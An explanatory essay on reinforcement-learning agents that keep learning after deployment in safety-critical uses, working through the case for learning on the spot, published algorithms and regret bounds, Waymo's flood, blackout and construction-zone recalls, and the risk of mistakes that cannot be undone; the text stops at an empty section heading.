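# Agents that keep learning after deployment in safety-critical settings: overconfidence, misuse and safeguards

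## What it means to train and test in the same place

In machine learning, an algorithm adjusts a piece of software's internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs are good enough. For most products, engineers then fix the parameters, test the result and release it, and the parameters stay the same until the next version. Some systems keep learning after release. The international standard *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (ISO/IEC, 2022) defines this "continuous learning", also called "continual learning" or "lifelong learning", as incremental training during the operation phase of a system's life.

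An agent is a system that chooses actions, such as a robot or a self-driving car. A learning agent also changes how it chooses them based on what happens. If it learns on public streets, it also makes its early mistakes there.

### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

Most research on agents that learn by acting belongs to reinforcement learning. The *Concept Paper*, guidance on machine learning from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), describes this method as training in which an agent practises in an environment, receives positive or negative rewards based on the effects of its actions, and has its parameters updated through this trial and error.

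Suppose a suitcase-sized robot carries parcels along pavements from a depot to people's doors. Its *state* is everything about the present that affects what happens next, including its position, speed and battery charge, the parcel on board, and the people and kerbs nearby. In practice the robot has only sensor readings of the state, and its cameras can miss a cyclist behind a van. An *action* is a command, such as a pair of wheel speeds held for one second. The *reward* is a number the designers attach to each step, perhaps +10 for a delivered parcel, −0.01 for every second that passes and −100 for a collision. Training has no other guide to what the designers care about, so if they forget to penalise blocking a wheelchair ramp, nothing in the training discourages it.

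The *policy* is the rule by which the robot picks an action in a given state, usually a neural network that outputs a probability for each possible action. The *value function* gives the total future reward to expect from a state s under a policy π:

V(s) = expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ, the discount factor, is a number just below 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. With γ at 0.99, the 10 points for a delivery 100 seconds away are worth about 3.7 now. Two spots on the pavement can give the same immediate reward but differ greatly in value because one is at the edge of a busy road. The robot only ever has an estimate of the true value function, built from the states it has passed through, and that estimate can be badly wrong in other states.

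*Exploration* means trying actions other than the one that currently looks best, to find out what they do. A robot that always takes the familiar street gathers no data on whether the alley is quicker or has steps. *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* (Sharma, Xu and colleagues, 2021) defines a learning algorithm as one that takes in everything the agent has experienced so far and outputs both an action to carry out now and a policy that represents its best guess at good behaviour. The action can differ from the one the policy would choose. Under a common scheme, the agent follows its best guess most of the time and takes a random action with some small probability. If that probability were one in a hundred and the delivery robot acted once a second, it would issue a random wheel command among pedestrians every minute or two.

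An *episode* is one attempt at the task, and a *reset* returns everything to its starting position for the next attempt. A reset takes no effort in a simulator, but somebody has to carry a real robot back to the depot. Typical experiments run thousands or millions of attempts, and Sharma and colleagues put the usual interval between resets at 100 to 1,000 steps, which is a few seconds to a few minutes of unassisted operation. Resets also hide some consequences of the agent's actions. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) points out that a reset can refill a resource the agent has used up, undo changes it has made to its surroundings, or rescue it from a bad position. A delivery robot that drains its battery at the far end of town starts the next episode at the depot with a full charge, so its training data don't include being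 stranded overnight and blocking the pavement.

### What a held-out test is for

Engineers usually train the system first in a simulator, in a closed yard or on recordings. They then test the finished policy on cases not used in training, because a good score on the training cases might only reflect memorisation. If the result satisfies them, they freeze the parameters and deploy the system.

*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) gives a clear example of the middle stage. Up to 96 robots practised manipulation tasks, such as packing phones, and their pooled experience trained one policy. People marked each attempt as a success or a failure and reset the scene. The researchers then ran 120 trials of each of five tasks, split evenly between two robots that had contributed no training data. Success rates at the largest fleet sizes ranged from 93.3 to 99.2 per cent (112 to 119 successes out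 of 120).

Such a figure supports a prediction that other robots of the same kind, doing these tasks under similar conditions, will succeed about as often. The prediction assumes, first, that the conditions of use resemble those of the test. EASA treats this as the central difficulty of certifying machine learning, and wants adequate confidence that a trained model will generalise to operational data it has never processed. In a later paper for aviation regulators, EASA ties the evidence to a "declared operational domain", the range of conditions the maker vouches for. This first assumption can fail for any system, frozen or not, for example when a new kind of scooter appears on the pavement. The second assumption is that the system in use is the same one that was tested. Freezing the parameters goes a long way towards guaranteeing this, but learning during use removes that guarantee.

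### When practice and performance are the same actions

Sharma and colleagues describe two ways to score an agent that trains without resets, as a delivery robot would if it kept learning on its rounds. In the deployment setting, the agent practises, and the researchers score only its best-guess policy, which they run from a proper starting position in trials that never feed back into training. The continuing setting has no separate trials, and the score is the average reward, over the agent's whole life, for the actions it actually took rather than those its best-guess policy would have taken. In their example of a house-cleaning robot, the first score reflects how well the robot can clean a messy house after practising, and the second reflects how clean the house stays throughout.

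When the delivery robot tries the alley and tips over on a step, the fall provides information under either score, but only the second score also counts it as a loss. In the second case, if the robot lands on someone's foot, that person is a passer-by rather than a member of the test staff.

Training and testing happen in the same place, in the sense meant here, when the same actions serve as both practice and performance. Sharing a physical location is not enough. A company could let its robot practise for a month in the streets it will serve, then freeze it and test it there. Training and testing would still be separate, although the practice would need the precautions of any trial on a public road. Meinert and colleagues list learning during use and the absence of resets as independent conditions. A robot that learns all day but is taken home in a van every evening has resets, while a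 frozen robot left outdoors for a year has none and learns nothing. The hardest combination is learning during use without resets, which Lu, Mordatch and Abbeel (2019) study in *Adaptive Online Planning for Continual Lifelong Learning* and call reset-free online learning. At every time step the agent must train and then immediately produce an action, and nothing ever restores an earlier state.

The continuing score is a long-run average, taken as the lifetime grows without limit, so any finite number of early collisions has no effect on it, provided the robot recovers and performs well afterwards. That is reasonable for comparing learning algorithms, but it makes the score useless as a measure of harm, because later good performance does not undo the harm to people hit in the first week.

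### Four kinds of adaptation

"Learning after deployment" covers several kinds of change. The ISO/IEC definition refers to training, which suggests a change of parameters. Meinert and colleagues use a broader definition that includes changes to parameters, memory or any other internal state, as long as new evidence can still influence later behaviour.

A *frozen system* brakes when its wheels slip on gravel, but past slips never change how it brakes. *Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a frozen system for comparison, a robot policy trained on human demonstrations and not updated afterwards. On four long tasks, including brewing tea and packing shoes, it scored 0.68 out of 1, averaged over the steps of each task.

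A system that engineers *retrain offline and replace* keeps slipping until the next release. The robots' recordings go back to the company, where engineers train a new version, test it and send it out. In *AI Autonomy*, Liu, Mazumder and colleagues (2022) say that learning normally stops once a model is in use, until engineers decide to restart it. RECAP, one of the methods Wang and colleagues compared, improves a policy in rounds from recorded runs and scored 0.77 on the long tasks. Each version is frozen while it works, so the version on the street is the same one that engineers tested.

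In the third case the *parameters change during use*, and after a few slips the robot brakes earlier. This is what Wang and colleagues built. Sixteen two-armed robots worked on eight tasks for four hours, producing about 60 robot-hours of data. A central computer kept updating one shared policy from their successes and failures and from the corrections of human operators, and sent the new version to the whole fleet every 50 training steps. The long-task score reached 0.91. (All these scores measure how much of the task got done and carry no information about injuries or near misses.)

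The system is a hard case for the definitions. Its updates change only the part of the network that generates movements and leave the part that processes images and language fixed. It still belongs here, because the survey *In-Context Learning for Robots* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) classifies updating any neural component at deployment as parameter adaptation, even if the rest stays frozen. The timing of the updates is harder to classify. Each robot finishes an attempt with one version before it fetches the next, which looks like very fast offline replacement. But the published procedure has no held-out test between an update and its dispatch to the robots. This seems a better dividing line than speed, because a company that replaced its software hourly and tested every version would still have a tested system on the road.

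In the fourth case, the *parameters stay fixed and the system adapts by planning or memory*. The delivery robot stores a note about the gravel and takes another street. Huang and colleagues write this condition as an equation in which the parameters keep their starting values at every step while the record of observations and actions grows. *Continual Learning without Continual Training* (2026) describes a classifier that works this way. It stores a few labelled examples of each class as they arrive and consults them to classify new inputs. The classifier only labels inputs and doesn't act on the world, but a robot can use the same mechanism.

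One method that Lu and colleagues tested, model predictive control, simulates many possible sequences of actions, carries out the first action of the best one and then plans again. In its pure form it has no learned parameters. If its model of the world does not change, it will produce much the same plan whenever it returns to the same state, however often that plan has failed. It adapted in these experiments because the researchers gave it a correct new model each time the simulated world changed. Nobody can do that for a robot on a pavement, which would need memory or learning to get a new model from its own sensors.

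The fourth case can be dangerous even though the parameters stay frozen, as they do in the first. A false note that a certain crossing is clear of traffic can send a robot into the road as surely as a bad update can. Huang and colleagues also point out that where a change is stored doesn't determine how long it lasts, since a memory can persist for years and a parameter update can be gone by the end of the day. They propose finding the source of a change by deleting the supplied examples, clearing the running internal summary, blocking access to past episodes and restoring the old parameters, in turn, to see which step brings back the old behaviour. Some systems will need all of these checks. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026), a study of agents built on language models, compares storing experience with training the parameters. It finds signs that training can improve how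 an agent uses its stored experience, which is a reason to combine the two.

### Safety-critical uses

A use is safety-critical when a wrong action, or a failure to act, can kill or seriously injure someone. The term describes the use rather than the algorithm. A policy that pours hot tea endangers very little in an empty laboratory but could scald a child in a nursery. Uses also differ in how critical they are. In aviation, EASA assigns each system an assurance level based on how critical it is and sets its requirements to match. For now, it accepts no machine-learning components at the two highest levels for airborne equipment, even if they learn from labelled examples, which is the best-understood method. It has left reinforcement learning to a later edition of its guidance.

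EASA grades how much a system decides for itself separately from how critical it is to safety. The scale starts with tools that only assist a human who takes every action. Such a tool can still be safety-critical, because a pilot may act on what it displays.

### The problem as Lu, Mordatch and Abbeel put it

Lu and colleagues present an algorithm that plans further ahead when its value estimates are uncertain. Their section on broader impact raises two concerns. First, most applications train in one setting and then operate in another without learning further, so robots meet novel situations in which the model is uncertain how to act. In a self-driving car, the result can be catastrophic. They argue that agents should therefore adapt gracefully, "training while acting". Second, someone may apply the algorithms where their decision-making "is not well understood or constrained", which "could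 lead to user overconfidence and misuse". They add that control in safety-critical settings needs more work, and that present deep-learning systems lack strong notions of causality and hierarchy.

They assert both points in a few sentences without arguing for either. The inference from "novel situations are dangerous" to "agents should learn while acting" assumes at least that the agent can learn in time. A car that meets an overturned lorry at motorway speed has no time for trial and error, and what it learns will help only if it meets a similar situation again. The inference also assumes that learning on the spot works better than stopping, calling for a person, or waiting for the engineers' next version.

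The second point treats poor understanding and poor constraint as one condition, but a system can have either without the other. A delivery robot mechanically limited to walking pace may be well constrained even if it is poorly understood, and a policy can be thoroughly analysed and still have no such limit. The paper also doesn't explain how poor understanding makes users overconfident, or what would count as misuse. Its experiments can't answer these questions because they use simulated bodies and mazes and involve no users.

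The remedy offered for the first danger can also make the second one worse, which the authors do not discuss. When an agent learns while acting, its decisions become harder to understand, because its policy can change after it has been analysed.

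## Novel situations and the case for learning on the spot

Lu and colleagues want agents to learn while acting because a fixed policy may have no good response to a situation that wasn't covered in training. But learning helps much more with some kinds of new situations than with others.

### What can shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a system learned from and those it meets in use. Suppose engineers trained the delivery robot in one quiet suburb. The simplest shift is to *new states*. For example, a market day fills the pavement with stalls that were absent from the robot's training, though its wheels respond as before and its job is the same. A change in how often familiar states occur is also this kind of shift. If the training data include one wet day and the robot then works through a wet month, it spends most of its time in the conditions it has practised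 least.

A shift of *dynamics* changes the consequences of an action. A worn tyre or black ice, for example, changes the probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′. Lu and colleagues simulate such shifts by varying the mass of a humanoid's arm between 50 and 300 per cent of normal, and by disabling a random joint of a four-legged robot every 2,000 steps. A shift of *goals* changes the reward, for example when the city bans robots from a cycle path they used to cross freely.

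The fourth form comes from the agent's *own behaviour*. The share of its time that an agent spends in a state s, with later steps counting for less, is

d(s) = (1 − γ) × [P(s₀ = s) + γP(s₁ = s) + γ²P(s₂ = s) + …]

and all of these probabilities after the first depend on the policy. A robot trained on recordings of a careful human operator may drift slightly nearer to the kerb than the operator ever did. It then has to steer from positions missing from the recordings, where its next error is likely to be larger. For a learning agent the problem never quite goes away, because each update changes the policy and with it the mix of states. Learning on the spot is a remedy for distribution shift and also one of its causes.

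Whether an agent faces a new state or a changed world depends on what it can observe. Lu and colleagues test this with Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that should match a target speed. In one version, the agent's observations include the changing target, so a new target is simply a new state. In the other, the observations don't reveal the change. TD3, a standard algorithm that learns a policy and a value function from stored experience, averaged a reward of 0.40 per step in the first version and −2.42 in the second. A sensor or message that reports a change can therefore make a hard problem easier without improving how the agent learns.

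### A flood and a blackout

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. On 20 April 2026, one of its cars, which was empty, came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road in San Antonio. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo submitted to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, the car detected water that it might not be able to cross and drove on at reduced speed. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the flood swept the car away. No one was injured. Waymo recalled all 3,791 vehicles running that driving system.

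Standing water on a fast road is an unusual state, and deep water also changes the dynamics, because a floating car no longer responds to its brakes and steering. The car detected the water but responded badly. Waymo's filing gives no cause, and outsiders can't tell how many floods the training data contained. The incident does show that detecting an unusual situation and responding well to it are separate abilities.

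The second case is the power cut that affected nearly a third of San Francisco on a Saturday in December 2025. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars already had a rule to treat junctions with dead traffic lights as four-way stops, though they sometimes asked the company for confirmation before crossing. They crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but requests for confirmation spiked, creating a backlog, and cars waiting for answers added to the congestion.

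No single junction was new to the system, but it was new for so many to be dark at once. The fleet also caused part of the shift in conditions, because waiting cars helped create the jams that other cars then had to deal with.

### The argument in four premises

Spelled out, the case for learning on the spot needs at least these premises:

1. Training cannot cover every situation.
2. A frozen policy can fail badly outside its training.
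3. An agent can learn fast enough on the spot.
4. Learning on the spot prevents more harm than it causes.

The first claim is close to certain if "cover" means "include an example of". By the end of 2025, Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles without a human driver. An event that never occurred in 100 million miles could still have a true rate as high as three per 100 million miles, at 95 per cent confidence and assuming that the miles are alike and independent. A fleet that drives the same distance again might therefore meet the event three times, and there are many kinds of rare event. *You Only Live Once* (Chen, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) starts from the same observation, that nobody can anticipate every situation in advance.

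However, a policy can handle a situation well without having been trained on it. The four-way-stop rule, for example, works at junctions where no Waymo car has ever encountered dark traffic lights. So the first premise matters only in combination with the second.

The second premise is also true, but it claims little, because a single flooded car is enough to establish that something "can" happen. In a controlled example, Chen and colleagues trained a policy to copy recorded behaviour and then put it into four simulated tasks that each differed from the recordings in some way. It completed none of them. *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes rare shifts as a major source of abrupt failure in learned driving systems.

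Such failures may rarely cause serious harm. Waymo claims that its cars have 95 per cent fewer serious crashes than human drivers, a figure that Rivers (2026) repeats in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* alongside a list of the cars' mistakes. If the figure is even roughly right, learning on the road has to reduce an already low rate of serious harm without adding errors of its own. Agents that learn can also fail outside their training. TD3 scored −2.42 in the changing Hopper world even though it was learning at every step. The second premise therefore gives no reason to prefer a learning agent unless the third also holds.

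### Adaptive Online Planning

Lu and colleagues propose Adaptive Online Planning, an algorithm intended to make learning on the spot work. It combines a planner, which simulates the future before each action, with a policy and a value function that learn from what the planner does.

A planner can only look so far ahead, which is a serious limitation for a hopping robot. A violent lunge may match the target speed perfectly for the next few steps and end in a fall just after the simulation stops. Adaptive Online Planning therefore scores each simulated sequence of H actions by the rewards along the way plus an estimate of everything that comes after:

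score = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(H−1) r_(H−1) + γ^H V̂(s_H)

The last term is the *terminal value*. V̂ is a learned estimate of the value of s_H, the last state in the simulated sequence. If V̂ is accurate, a plan that leaves the robot toppling gets a low score even though the sequence ends before the robot falls.

Six neural networks, trained separately on the agent's experience, each estimate the value of a state. The algorithm combines their estimates into a figure between the average and the maximum. With the paper's setting and only two networks, estimates of 0 and 100 would combine to about 62. This optimism draws the agent towards states on which the networks disagree, and so it learns more about them. That makes sense in a simulator, but among pedestrians the opposite bias would probably be better.

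At each step, the algorithm starts from the better-scoring of two plans: what remains of its previous plan, or the actions its learned policy would take. It then sets how far ahead to look. If its six estimates of the current state's value differ by more than a set amount, it uses the full horizon of 80 steps. Otherwise it computes the Bellman error, which is the difference between the average value estimate at points along the plan and the value found by simulating the rest of the plan. It looks ahead as far as that error stays large. It needs both signals because, in these experiments, a changed world raises the Bellman error but not the spread of the estimates. In familiar conditions the horizon can shrink to a single step, and the agent then mostly follows its learned policy.

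Next, the algorithm makes 40 noisy variations of the plan, simulates them and averages them, giving far more weight to those that score well. It can repeat this up to eight times. When a round improves the score by less than 1 per cent (5 per cent after the first round), the algorithm has an 80 per cent chance of stopping. This randomness means it doesn't always stop at the first plan that seems finished. The agent then carries out the first action and stores the result. It updates its networks every few steps.

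The Hopper results, averaged over each agent's whole run and over five runs per method, are these:

| Method | Target speed fixed | Target changes, visible | Target changes, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive Online Planning | 0.12 | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| POLO (ensemble, always full horizon) | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Full planner (no learning) | 0.36 | −0.28 | −0.30 |
| TD3 (learned policy) | 0.23 | 0.40 | −2.42 |
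| PPO (learned policy) | −14.4 | −14.2 | −13.1 |

PPO, another widely used learning algorithm, did about as badly when nothing changed, so the changes can't explain its failure. TD3 did badly only when the change was hidden. In one recorded run, it reached the new target speed by falling over, and after that it couldn't hop or learn much. The full planner, which has no terminal value, matched each new speed closely but kept falling and getting up again. POLO, an earlier planning method that adds an ensemble's estimate at the end of every plan, did at least as well as the new algorithm in all three columns.

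The new algorithm's main advantage is that it simulates fewer steps. On average across the test environments, it simulated about 12 per cent as many steps as the full planner, while POLO simulated 37.5 per cent. The new algorithm's figure ranged from 1.4 to 16.6 per cent depending on the environment. This saving could determine whether the method can run at all on a robot with a small on-board computer.

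The saving is little evidence about the third premise, though, because the researchers gave every method a perfect new model at each change of world, including the new rewards and dynamics. The agent never had to discover that a joint had failed or that its arm had become three times as heavy. That discovery is the dangerous part for a real robot, which has to make some movements whose results it can't predict. "Fast enough" can mean using little computing time or making few real mistakes, and Lu and colleagues measured computing time.

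Their other tests support the same conclusion. Given a perfect model, the full planner, which learns nothing, scored 4.40 against Adaptive Online Planning's 4.10 on the four-legged robot with failing joints, and 1.88 against 1.78 on the humanoid with the changing arm. The best evidence that learning itself helped comes from a maze with a reward only at the goal. When new goals kept appearing between the same walls, Adaptive Online Planning averaged 0.85 and the full planner 0.69. When the walls moved too, the averages were 0.69 and 0.58, a difference well within the variation between runs.

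### What the regret bound is worth

Lu and colleagues also offer a mathematical guarantee. Regret is the reward an agent loses by comparison with the best available policy. They split it into what the agent loses during the H steps of its plan and what it loses afterwards because the plan left it in a worse position. This second part, the *long-term regret*, is the value of the state that an ideal planner would have reached after H steps minus the value of the state that the agent did reach. In the main text they prove that it is at most

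2R_max / (γ^H (1 − γ)) + 2ε_V + ε_P

R_max is the largest reward, positive or negative, possible in a single step. ε_V is the largest error in the agent's value estimates, and ε_P is the largest gap between the value of the agent's future behaviour and that of perfect behaviour.

Suppose the reward limit is 1, the discount is 0.99, the horizon is 20 steps and, in the agent's favour, both error terms are zero. Then γ^H is 0.99²⁰, or about 0.818, and the bound is 2 / (0.818 × 0.01), or about 244.5. But the value of a state must lie between −100 and 100, since 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100, so no agent can lose more than 200 in this way. The bound is therefore larger than the largest possible loss. This is true at every horizon, because the bound equals 200 / γ^H and γ^H is less than 1.

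The appendix contains a tighter version with an extra factor of (1 − γ^H) in the numerator:

2R_max (1 − γ^H) / (γ^H (1 − γ)) + 2ε_V + ε_P

The planner prefers its own plan to the ideal one only if the extra reward during the plan seems to make up for a worse ending. Two plans can differ by at most 2 points per step, which adds up to about 36.4 over 20 discounted steps, or 44.5 when measured from the end of the plan. This limit is informative because it is well below the possible 200.

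However, it gets weaker as the horizon gets longer. With the same discount, the appendix version passes 200 at 69 steps and reaches about 247 at 80 steps, the full horizon in the experiments. The case for looking further ahead when uncertain depends on a different part of the formula. The total regret includes errors in the value estimates multiplied by γ^H, so these errors count for 82 per cent of their size at 20 steps and 45 per cent at 80.

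The calculation also set two quantities to zero, though novelty makes both of them large. After a real change in the world, nobody knows how wrong the value estimates are or how badly the agent will behave from then on. If the agent has fallen somewhere it can't get out of, ε_P alone may be close to 200.

### One life to finish the task

Chen and colleagues study *single-life reinforcement learning*, a setting closer to the flooded road. Their example is a rescue robot that knows a building from before it collapsed and has one attempt to fetch an object from it. In this setting, an agent has stored experience from a related environment and must finish the task in a single long trial, without resets or human help. The new environment differs in its dynamics or starting state, but the goal is the same. Often the only reward comes at the end.

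Chen and colleagues find that the obvious approach, training the agent beforehand and continuing to train it during the attempt, often goes wrong for a reason that bears directly on the third premise. The value function is accurate only near states the agent has already visited. Elsewhere it will overestimate some states, and the agent heads for those. Nothing directs the agent back to familiar states, so it can keep moving through unfamiliar ones indefinitely.

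Their method, Q-weighted adversarial learning (QWALE), rewards the agent for returning to states like those in its earlier experience. While the agent acts, a second network learns to distinguish states in that experience from states in the current attempt. For each state, the network outputs a probability q that the state came from earlier experience, and the agent receives a bonus of −log(1 − q). The bonus is about 2.3 when q is 0.9 and about 0.1 when q is 0.1.

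Familiar states may be far from the goal, so QWALE favours those that seemed to lead to success. When training the second network, it gives each earlier state a weight of exp(Q(s, a) − b). Here Q(s, a) is the total future reward expected after taking action a in state s, as estimated from the earlier training, and b is the Q-value at the agent's current state. The bonus therefore draws the agent towards the more promising states it knows. QWALE keeps training the policy and value function on old and new experience until the task is done.

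Each method had ten attempts at each of four simulated tasks, with a limit of 200,000 steps per attempt. Unfinished attempts count as 200,000 steps in the averages.

| Task and what was new | QWALE: average steps (successes) | Continued training: average steps (successes) |
|---|---|---|
| Moving a mug from an unfamiliar position | 44,400 (9 of 10) | 123,700 (7 of 10) |
| Crossing a plane in a strong side wind | 61,000 (8 of 10) | 198,100 (1 of 10) |
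| Running a course with added hurdles | 74,300 (10 of 10) | 128,900 (5 of 10) |
| Closing two kitchen doors instead of one | 79,900 (8 of 10) | 112,500 (6 of 10) |

Chen and colleagues report 20 to 60 per cent more success with methods of this type, and say that QWALE took 20 to 40 per cent fewer steps than the next best method. These margins are uncertain because each task had only ten attempts. On the mug task, for example, the runner-up averaged 61,500 steps, and both methods had standard errors above 24,000. In the wind, the advantage over plain continued training is too large to be luck. Adding an exploration bonus to continued training reduced its total successes from 19 to 15 out of 40, which suggests that these agents needed direction more than variety.

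The step counts are a problem for the third premise. At ten actions a second, a robot would need about 1.25 to 2.25 hours to take the average numbers of steps listed for QWALE in the table, and about 3 to 5.5 hours for the continued training averages. The quickest typical result was in the wind, where half of the attempts finished within about 1,700 steps, or just under three minutes. A car travelling at 40 mph that first detects water 100 metres ahead has less than six seconds before reaching it, enough for about 56 actions at the same rate.

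Chen and colleagues also assume that there are no traps, meaning that the agent can recover from any mistake on its own. They modified the running robot so that it could get back on its feet, with difficulty, after flipping over. The San Antonio car could not recover on its own. What a learner can achieve when some mistakes are permanent is a separate subject.

Later work has applied the idea to physical machines. *Real-Time Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Tasks with a Parallel Soft Robot* (2025) describes a flexible robot that learns balancing tasks in one continuous deployment, without episodes or resets. When learning to balance at arbitrary points proved unstable, the researchers arranged the tasks from easy to hard. That requires someone to control what the robot meets first, which nobody can do in a flood. Wang and colleagues' fleet improved within four hours of real work, but it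 relied on sixteen robots, repeated attempts and human corrections.

The third premise therefore holds for some tasks and some meanings of "fast enough". Agents can learn within minutes or hours if they survive their early mistakes and can keep trying. As far as I know, none of these results supports learning within the few seconds before a crash.

### Whether learning prevents more harm than it causes

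The fourth premise compares two quantities. Suppose a robot meets a new situation and engineers would need some time to send out a fix. Let n be the number of times the robot will meet the situation again before the fix arrives, and h the harm that learning would avoid each time. Let L be the harm the robot does while it learns, and F the harm that follows if the new lesson spoils something it used to do well. Learning on the spot pays only if

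n × h > L + F

Neither Lu and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues measured any of these. They scored agents by rewards and step counts in simulated worlds with no bystanders.

Neural networks tend to lose old skills when they train on new data, and *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) argues that this is more dangerous when the agent is acting as it learns. Engineers can catch the loss in a test if the training happens offline, but a robot that learns to cope with gravel while out on the street may get worse at handling kerbs, and the problem may not show until it reaches one.

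The inequality also leaves out that an agent needs a signal that it made a mistake before it can learn from it. Between 1 October and 6 November 2026, Waymo's cars were involved in eight incidents in closed freeway lanes, and three more followed on 9 November, according to Rivers. The company reported no collisions or injuries. The cars endangered road workers but happened not to hit them. An agent rewarded for progress and penalized for collisions would therefore have scored well on all of these drives, and learning from them would have strengthened its habit of driving in closed lanes. Someone outside the car has to label such drives as failures, which removes much of the speed advantage of learning on the spot.

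### Stopping, and retraining later

Even if all four premises were true, the conclusion wouldn't follow, because another response might prevent more harm. For example, the car could stop or avoid the situation while engineers prepare and test a new version.

*Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* gives two reasons against waiting for retraining. Some agents can't be taken out of service, and the old system performs poorly while it collects data from the new conditions, which can be dangerous. The second reason counts equally against learning on the spot, because the agent also performs poorly until it has learned. An agent can also collect some data safely. For example, a car that stops at the water's edge can record what the water looks like.

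In San Antonio, stopping was plainly the better response, and Waymo described the defect as a tendency to slow but not stop. The same day, the company used weather rules and map changes to restrict where and when its whole fleet could drive, so the other cars benefited without any car having to learn from the flood.

But the restriction was incomplete. In May, after it took effect, several Waymo cars got stuck in floods in Atlanta. AJC (2026) reports that one passenger's car got stuck three times on a single trip, and that a 20-minute commute took two and a half hours. Waymo said the streets had flooded before any flash flood advisory went out. Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026) reports that Waymo then stopped the service altogether in the affected cities.

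The record on construction zones is worse. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six events in Phoenix in April 2026 in which cars drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones. Waymo decided on a recall on 8 June. According to NHTSA, the remedy was software to avoid such zones and to recognise when a car was already inside one. The cars returned to freeways on 25 June. By November, California had barred them from its freeways again, calling their repeated entries into construction zones an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then took its cars off freeways nationwide and recalled 4,488 vehicles. It was still working on a permanent fix at the end of November.

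School buses are a more ordinary example. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo acknowledged that its cars, after stopping for a school bus, sometimes drove on before the bus had switched off its lights or folded in its stop arm. Waymo updated the software. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the NTSB, the US accident investigator, is examining further incidents in Austin from January 2026, and that most of the violations now under review by the road-safety regulator happened after the update. A stopped school bus is a foreseeable situation, so retraining can evidently fail on familiar problems as well as new ones.

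These cases weaken the assumption that a later release will solve the problem. They give less support to the idea that cars should learn by themselves, because passing a school bus or driving through an empty work zone usually brings no immediate penalty to learn from. The reliable way to end the exposure was to keep the cars away from the situation.

Driverless cars generally stop when they are unsure, as Fortune (2025) noted in its coverage of the San Francisco blackout, but a car that stops in a live lane or a junction can be a hazard. The problem is worse when a whole fleet becomes unsure at once. Fortune (2025) also quoted a local newspaper describing Waymo cars "blocking intersections" and "compounding gridlock". Stopping works best if the car recognises the problem early and has somewhere to go, or if someone else can take over. Hu and colleagues' system hands control to an expert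 when it predicts danger, then trains on what the expert did.

The blackout is also the strongest case for learning on the spot. The same question came up thousands of times in a day, which provided many examples to learn from. The usual error was to wait too long, and each confirmation from the company could have served as a training example. A fleet that learned from the first few hundred answers might have asked far fewer questions by the evening. But all of its cars might also have learned to cross intersections too boldly while the traffic lights were out.

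Waymo instead began sending its cars information about regional power cuts, so a car at a dead signal can take into account that the power is out across the whole district. This is similar to including the target speed in Hopper's observations, and the cars don't have to learn anything at the junction.

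## Mistakes that cannot be undone

Chen and colleagues assumed that their agents could recover from any mistake. Most of the theory of learning by trial and error relies on the same assumption, usually through its definition of success.

### What a regret guarantee covers

Over T steps, an agent's regret is

Reg(T) = (r*₁ − r₁) + (r*₂ − r₂) + … + (r*_T − r_T)

where r_t is the reward the agent gets at step t and r*_t is what the best available policy would have got. An algorithm has *sublinear* regret if Reg(T) / T approaches zero as T grows. Suppose every reward lies between 0 and 1 and regret grows like √T. After a million steps the agent has lost 1,000 points, or a thousandth of a point per step. After 100 million steps the average loss is a tenth of that.

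This is a good guarantee for a robot learning which street is quicker, but like the continuing score, it averages harm over many steps, so even severe harm can have little effect on the result. If a fatal collision loses one point, the maximum for any step, a regret of 1,000 is compatible with 1,000 fatal collisions. The average regret per step still approaches zero as long as the collisions become rarer.

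The comparison with the best policy causes a second problem. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) points out that standard online learning compares the agent with the best policy on the same sequence of inputs. Suppose the delivery robot drives into a canal. From then on its camera shows dark water and no action helps, so the best policy would do no better on those inputs and the robot's regret stops growing.

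A fairer comparison is with a robot that followed the best policy from the start and is still delivering parcels. Measured this way, the robot in the canal loses reward at every remaining step, so its regret grows in proportion to T. But no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret of this kind by trial and error alone. If an agent must choose between two identical doors, one leading to a reward of 1 at every step forever and the other to none, it has an even chance of choosing wrongly, so its expected regret is about T/2. It cannot switch doors after learning which was better.

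Small risks also add up quickly. If each exploratory action has a 0.1 per cent chance of catastrophe, the chance of surviving 1,000 of them is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. A robot that acts once a second and explores one time in a hundred would take 1,000 exploratory actions in about 28 hours. A 99 per cent chance of surviving all 1,000 would require a risk of about 1 in 100,000 per action.

Exploring less over time helps, but often not enough. Suppose the robot explores with probability 1/√t at step t. After a million steps it has explored about 2,000 times, or 0.2 per cent of the steps, and that share keeps falling towards zero. Its chance of having survived is about 14 per cent and also keeps falling, because survival depends on the total number of risks taken.

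An asymptotically optimal agent is one whose behaviour eventually becomes as good as possible in whatever situation it has reached. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) proves that such an agent must try everything infinitely often, and so eventually makes every conceivable event either happen or become inaccessible. One such event is the agent's own destruction, so the agent is eventually either destroyed or left unable to bring about its destruction, which counts as incapacitation. The result concerns unlimited time and does not establish when either outcome will occur.

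### Keeping a way back

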